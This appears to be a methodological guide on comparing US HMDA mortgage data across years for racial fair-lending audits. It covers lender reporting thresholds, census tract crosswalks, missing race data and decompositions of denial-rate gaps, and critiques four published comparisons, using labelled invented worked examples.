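A comparison across years can use only the detail available in every year. In a study that crosses 2018, this means merging cash-out refinancing with other refinancing, combining the detailed race codes into the broad groups, and rounding older loan amounts to the same $10,000 intervals as the newer ones. DTI and CLTV also have to be left out of the model for every year, though an auditor can include them in a separate analysis that starts in 2018.

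The same code can mean different things in different years. In the race field, 4 meant Hispanic through 2003 and has meant Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander since 2004.

Lenders could report up to three reasons for a denial before 2018 and can now report up to four, as the Philadelphia Fed notes. The share of denials for which lenders cite credit history could therefore rise simply because they have room for another reason. The effect is probably small, since about 85% of the denials in the Minneapolis Fed's study had only one reason listed.

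Income bands set in fixed dollar amounts also become less comparable over time. If wages grow 4% a year, an applicant who earns $48,000 in the first year earns about $58,400 five years later and moves into a higher band, even though their income has not risen relative to other people's. The Philadelphia Fed avoids this by dividing the applicant's income by the metropolitan area's median family income in the same year. That median can jump when a county joins or leaves the area, so the bank publishes a spreadsheet of boundary changes and warns that trends by income are not comparable in some places.

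### Hold the set of lenders constant

An invented market shows what can happen when small lenders stop reporting.

| | White applications | White denials | Black applications | Black denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lenders | 80,000 | 8,000 (10%) | 10,000 | 2,000 (20%) |
| Small lenders | 6,000 | 720 (12%) | 4,000 | 1,400 (35%) |
| All | 86,000 | 8,720 (10.1%) | 14,000 | 3,400 (24.3%) |

The gap is 14.1 points, calculated from unrounded rates. If a new threshold exempts the small lenders from reporting the next year, the file contains only the large lenders and the gap falls to 10.0 points, a drop of more than a quarter, even though no lender changed its decisions. Dropping the small lenders from the first year as well gives a gap of 10.0 points in both years.

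The example exaggerates the real losses. Its small lenders take 10% of all applications and 29% of those from Black applicants. The Philadelphia Fed's *Home Mortgage Explorer Data Source* cites a CFPB finding that about 13% fewer institutions reported in 2017, partly because of a new threshold, but that the lenders affected by the threshold had made under 1% of the loans reported for 2016. If the small lenders in the example took a tenth as many applications, their departure would lower the gap only from 10.6 points to 10.0. The effect could be larger in remote rural counties, where small lenders matter more.

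Avery, in *Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) Lender File*, counted 5,569 reporting lenders for 2019 and 4,527 for 2020, the year the reporting threshold for closed-end loans rose. The count was 4,484 for 2022 and 5,129 for 2023, when the old threshold applied again. An auditor can hold the set of lenders constant across such changes.

One way to compare years is to build a panel, which keeps only the lenders that reported in every year of the study. This is difficult across 2018 because the lender identifiers changed. Avery's file, published by the Philadelphia Fed, links lenders across the change and goes back to 1990. It also names each lender's parent company. If one lender buys another, the auditor should combine their records for the earlier years too. Otherwise the buyer's applicants will seem to change suddenly. The ownership links are less reliable for independent mortgage companies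 because Avery had to search the internet for their common owners, and he says the file surely misses some.

The other way is to apply the strictest threshold of the period to every year. Lenders can then enter and leave the sample, but the same rule applies throughout. A panel is better for studying whether particular lenders changed, but it leaves out new lenders, so a constant threshold is better for studying the whole market.

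Either method requires removing duplicates first. Avery found one lender's records under two identifiers in the updated files for 2018 and 2019, and 23 duplicated records in the 2023 One-Year file. Avery still recommends the updated files over the Snapshots because the updates correct errors. Checking a trend against the Snapshots as well is useful because lenders had a similar amount of time to correct each one.

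### Convert the census tracts

Any comparison of neighborhoods that spans 2022 must account for new tract boundaries. The Urban Institute warns that users cannot directly compare its tract files from before and after the change.

Researchers usually convert one set into the other with a crosswalk, a table of the share of each old tract that belongs to each new one. NHGIS, a census data project at the University of Minnesota, provides crosswalks with weights estimated for this purpose. The calculation is

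count in new tract j = Σ weight(i, j) × count in old tract i

where the sum runs over all old tracts i. The auditor should convert the counts of applications and denials for each group and only then divide them, because the weights do not work on rates.

A crosswalk assumes that applications were spread across the old tract in the same way as whatever its weights measure, such as population. In the previous section's example, the mostly minority half of a split tract had 30 of the 100 applications, but population weights would give it 50. This error would matter in a redlining audit, which looks for places with few applications. Where an old tract split cleanly, the auditor can avoid the error by adding the new tracts back together and comparing the same area in both years.

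The auditor should also classify areas by one census throughout, so that a neighborhood isn't relabeled "mostly minority" partway through the study just because the census data changed. About 1% of records list no census tract. The Urban Institute gives them placeholder codes so that county and state totals add up. For Connecticut, the Philadelphia Fed used tracts to map the new planning regions back to the old counties.

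### Treat missing race the same way each year and report every correction

An auditor comparing years has to treat records without race the same way in every year, whether by dropping them, reweighting, or keeping an "unknown" group. Organizations sometimes change their method between annual reports, as NCRC did in 2024, so a reader who takes one figure from each report may see a jump caused by the change in method.

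Using the same rule every year isn't enough if the pattern of missing race changes. If the invented market from the section on missing race has complete records one year and is missing race mainly on denials the next, dropping the incomplete records makes the gap seem to fall from 10 points to 8.4. The auditor should calculate the share of approvals and the share of denials without race in each year, and reweight by lender, loan purpose and decision if those shares change.

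Corrections can overlap. For instance, removing small lenders also changes the share of records without race. The final table should give the change in the gap with no corrections, with each correction alone, and with all of them together. A finding that holds in every row doesn't depend on which of these sets of corrections the auditor chooses.

The table also needs a margin of error. For a change between two years, the standard error is approximately

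√ Σ [r × (1 − r) / N]

where r is a denial rate, N is the number of decided applications, and the sum covers both groups in both years. If a lender decides 100 Black applications and 1,000 White ones each year, with denial rates of 20% and 10%, the standard error is 5.8 points. The gap would have to move by more than 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

### Market shifts that look like changes in fairness

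Even when the rules stay the same, the gap can change because the market changes. The clearest case is refinancing, since owners replace their old loans more often when interest rates fall and less often when rates rise. The Reinvestment Fund (2023), a nonprofit lender that studies housing markets, found that refinancing in Philadelphia fell sharply as rates climbed in 2022. Over the previous decade, the share of home-purchase applications there that became loans had stayed just above 70%.

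Popick found larger raw gaps for conventional refinancing than for home purchase, so a study that pools the two will tend to find a smaller gap when refinancing falls. Refinancing can also rise more among some groups than others. NCRC reports that White and Asian borrowers led the 2020 surge. Home purchase has been steadier recently, and Richardson put the number of families buying homes at about 2.9 million in each of the three years to 2025.

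Higher interest rates also raise debt-to-income ratios. The nurse's $216,000 loan costs about $911 a month at 3% and $1,365 at 6.5%. Her DTI is 44% at the higher rate and would be 37% at the lower one, with the same house, income and other debts. Suppose lenders refuse everyone above 50%, and a rise in rates pushes 8% of White applicants and 14% of Black applicants above that limit. The raw gap in denial rates grows by 6 points although every lender applies its old rule. These applicants have lost access to credit, so an audit of access should report the change, while an audit of underwriting should hold DTI constant. For years before 2018, which lack DTI, an auditor can estimate the mortgage payment from the loan amount and that year's average interest rate, then divide the payment by income.

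Growth in online applications affects the gap mainly by increasing the share of records without race. The public file doesn't identify online applicants, so the closest available check is whether the gap changed most at the lenders where that share rose most.

### Splitting a change in the gap

An auditor can separate shifts in the mix of applications from changes in denial rates with a decomposition. Sort applications into classes s, such as home purchase and refinancing. For each racial group, let w(s) be the share of its applications in class s and r(s) its denial rate there. The change in the group's overall denial rate between two years is exactly

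Σ [change in w(s)] × [average r(s)] + Σ [average w(s)] × [change in r(s)]

where the averages are over the two years. The sum on the left is the composition part, which arises because applications moved between classes. The sum on the right is the within-class part, which arises because denial rates changed for the same type of application. The auditor calculates both parts for each group and subtracts the White figures from the Black ones.

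In this invented market, interest rates rise between the two years.

| | White: share of applications | White: denial rate | Black: share of applications | Black: denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, home purchase | 40% | 8% | 50% | 16% |
| Year 1, refinancing | 60% | 14% | 50% | 28% |
| Year 1, all | 100% | 11.6% | 100% | 22.0% |
| Year 2, home purchase | 80% | 8% | 80% | 17% |
| Year 2, refinancing | 20% | 16% | 20% | 32% |
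| Year 2, all | 100% | 9.6% | 100% | 20.0% |

The raw gap is 10.4 points in both years, so a chart would show no change. The decomposition gives a different picture:

| | Composition | Within class | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black denial rate | −4.05 | +2.05 | −2.0 |
| White denial rate | −2.80 | +0.80 | −2.0 |
| Gap | −1.25 | +1.25 | 0 |

The gap widened from 8 points to 9 for home purchase and from 14 to 16 for refinancing, but the combined figure did not show this because refinancing declined. In the market where small lenders stopped reporting, the change in the mix of lender sizes accounts for the entire 4.1-point fall.

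The within-class part includes anything that changed inside a class, such as applicants' credit scores, so it is not a measure of discrimination. Finer classes remove more of these changes but leave fewer applications in each class, and a class that is empty in one year has no denial rate to compare.

### Four published comparisons

Researchers have compared HMDA years in different ways. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Mortgage Lending*, Lee and Floridi (2020) used 2011 data to argue that lenders should choose between prediction models by weighing their trade-offs instead of applying pass-or-fail fairness tests. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* repeated the analysis on 2021 data. The preprint *Persistent Racial Disparities in U.S. Home Mortgage Lending* (2025) followed approval rates from 2007 to 2016. The Philadelphia Fed's *Home Mortgage Explorer* first covered 2010 to 2021 and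 now runs to 2023. NCRC asked whether the gains of Black and Hispanic borrowers after 2020 were real.

| Comparison | Breaks it crosses | How it handles them |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Floridi (2011) with *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2021) | Tracts (2012), thresholds (2017, 2018, 2020), new fields and credit lines (2018) | Same models and sampling, no DTI or CLTV in either year, but no common loan categories or lender panel |
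| *Persistent Racial Disparities in U.S. Home Mortgage Lending* (2007–2016) | Tracts (2012) | Stops before the 2017 and 2018 changes, with no lender panel or tract conversion |
| Philadelphia Fed (2010–2021) | Tracts (2012), thresholds (2017, 2018, 2020), new fields and credit lines (2018) | Shared categories, separate loan purposes, a warning about thresholds, but no lender panel |
| NCRC (2018–2021) | Closed-end threshold (2020), rising share of records without race | Warns about missing race but does not correct for it |

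Lee and Floridi imagined a lender with $1 billion to lend that approves the applicants its model ranks as most likely to repay. They plotted the expected value of the loans against the share of Black applicants the model denied. They disclaimed any finding about discrimination, and their sample was not meant to support one. It contained 50,000 accepted and 50,000 denied applications, although lenders had accepted 75.6% of the full set. In the sample, lenders approved 52% of White applicants and 29% of Black applicants, so the Black approval rate was 56% of the White rate. Lee and Floridi compared that ratio with the 80% threshold in US employment guidelines. Reweighting the sample to match the full set gives approval rates of roughly 77% for White applicants and 56% for Black applicants, which raises the ratio to about 73%.

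The 2021 study used the same sampling, so half of its applications were denials too. Comparing the two studies therefore can't show whether lenders became stricter or more lenient over the decade. The studies may also define approval differently. The 2021 study counts purchased loans as approved, while Lee and Floridi dropped records without income, which would have removed many purchased loans. The 2021 study's loan purposes also include a separate code for cash-out refinancing, which didn't exist in 2011.

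It is safer to compare how models rank within each year. In both years, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, produced larger racial differences than logistic regression on every fairness measure except predictive parity. On predictive parity, the difference between the two models was 30 points in the 2011 data and 15 points in the 2021 data. The drop might reflect a change in lending, but it could equally come from the different records. The 2021 study presents its result as a test of the method and claims no trend in lending.

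The preprint covers a decade of data ending in 2016, before the new fields were added, so it avoids most reporting breaks. It reports that the Black–White gap in approval rates fell from 28 percentage points in 2008 to just over 16 in 2016, and suggests that stronger regulation may have helped. But it pools home-purchase and refinancing loans, and the split between them changed with interest rates over those years. It also doesn't follow a fixed set of lenders through the crisis, which closed many of them. People with weak credit may also have applied less after the crash, which would narrow the gap without any change in how lenders treated similar applicants.

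The preprint's figures also conflict. The headline gap for 2014 to 2016 is 21.1 points, but the yearly rates for 2015 and 2016 imply a gap of about 17 points in those years. If the three years were of similar size, the 2014 gap would have to be about 29 points, which exceeds the preprint's stated maximum of 28 for the whole period. The claim that algorithms may have caused the disparities can't be tested with these files, because lenders did not report automated underwriting results until 2018.

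The Philadelphia Fed's explorer tool follows much of the procedure by using one denial-rate formula for every year, keeping only first-lien loans on owner-occupied homes, and leaving out withdrawn, incomplete and purchased records. It also drops applicants whose race is unknown, which is consistent but doesn't correct for changes in the pattern of missing race data. Its listed exclusions don't include credit lines, so its data from 2018 on may contain some first-lien lines of credit.

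These gaps in the method matter less for large changes. The Philadelphia Fed gives the example of Delaware, where the denial rate for Black home buyers fell from 20.9% in 2010 to 11.6% in 2021. If lenders that stopped reporting had taken 1% of those applications and denied every one, the rate would have fallen only to 20.1%. If race was recorded on every application in 2010 but missing on 5% of approvals and 25% of denials by 2021, the rate would have fallen to about 17.3%. Both together could not produce the drop to 11.6%, so most of it probably reflects a real change in applicants or lending. Smaller changes are more likely to come from reporting changes. Elzayn and colleagues found that the national Black–White gap was fairly stable until 2016 and narrower afterwards, but the narrowing coincides with the new reporting thresholds and the addition of credit lines to the data.

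The share of home-purchase loans going to Black and Hispanic borrowers rose slightly after 2020, but NCRC warned that the rise might be a result of the growing number of loans with no race reported. Those loans went to borrowers with higher incomes and carried smaller premiums over the average interest rate (0.34 percentage points, against 0.43 overall), which suggests that more of the borrowers were White or Asian.

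An increase in missing race data can create a false gain in the Black share of loans if that share is calculated only among loans with race reported. Suppose Black borrowers take out 8% of all loans but only 4% of those with no race reported, and the share with no race reported rises from 10.8% to 13.6%, as it did among originated loans between 2018 and 2020. With no change in lending, the Black share of loans with race reported rises from 8.5% to 8.6%, while loans reported as going to Black borrowers fall from 7.6% to 7.5% of all loans. If NCRC's 2021 figures used all loans, the missing data would have slightly hidden a gain and could not have created one. Either way, the effect is about a tenth of a percentage point, although it would be larger if the missing records had grown faster or differed more from the rest.

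NCRC also compared its 2021 figures with Dietrich's for 1999 and reported that the share of FHA home-purchase loans missing race data had risen by 16.2 percentage points. It cautioned that rule changes prevent a direct comparison. Dietrich also defined missing race more broadly than NCRC did, so an auditor would have to recalculate both years' figures from the loan records before treating the difference as a trend.
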